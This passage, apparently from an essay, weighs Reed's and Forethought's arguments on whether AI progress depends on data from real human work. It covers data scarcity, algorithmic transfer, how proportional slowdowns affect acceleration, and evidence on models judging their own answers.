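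Both sides therefore accept that models need data from real work, and they disagree mainly about how much and how soon.

Reed's first premise, that skill comes from practice, fits the mixed results on transfer. The claim that the data don't exist is too strong, since companies are already paying people to create them. Better methods can also get much more out of even a few examples, as Agashe and colleagues did with 50 programs in the language Q. The argument about simulation is sound for facts that somebody has to observe, such as what customers want, but the Atari experiment suggests that a small amount of outside feedback may help a lot.

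Forethought's case depends on an algorithm that nobody has found yet. Humans show by example that such learning is possible, but Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will achieve it, and also counts on other routes, such as models that learn while they work. It accepts that much of the past progress in training efficiency may have come from better data. AlphaZero only partly supports the idea that algorithms transfer, because success in three board games doesn't show that the algorithm would work where people dispute the result.

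Recordings of 1,000 people over four months contain 300 years of experience, but no complete project that took longer than four months. They also show what people did, but often not whether it was right. A better algorithm might learn more from a forecaster's reasoning, but checking the forecast would still require waiting for the events.

Forethought also argues that losing human-quality data would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still faster than the last. The argument works only if the proportional slowdown stays about the same. If the lack of data doubled the time for the first advance, quadrupled it for the second and multiplied it by eight for the third, each would take 24 months.

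Whether the handicap grows depends partly on whether models' ability to judge keeps up with their ability to produce. Song and colleagues found that a fixed judge becomes less useful as the model it judges gets stronger, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. But when models judged their own answers, larger models closed a greater share of the gap to a perfect score, at least with the better judging methods. That result favours Forethought's position, but it comes from mathematics problems with known answers. On trivia, larger models were no better at picking out their own correct answers.
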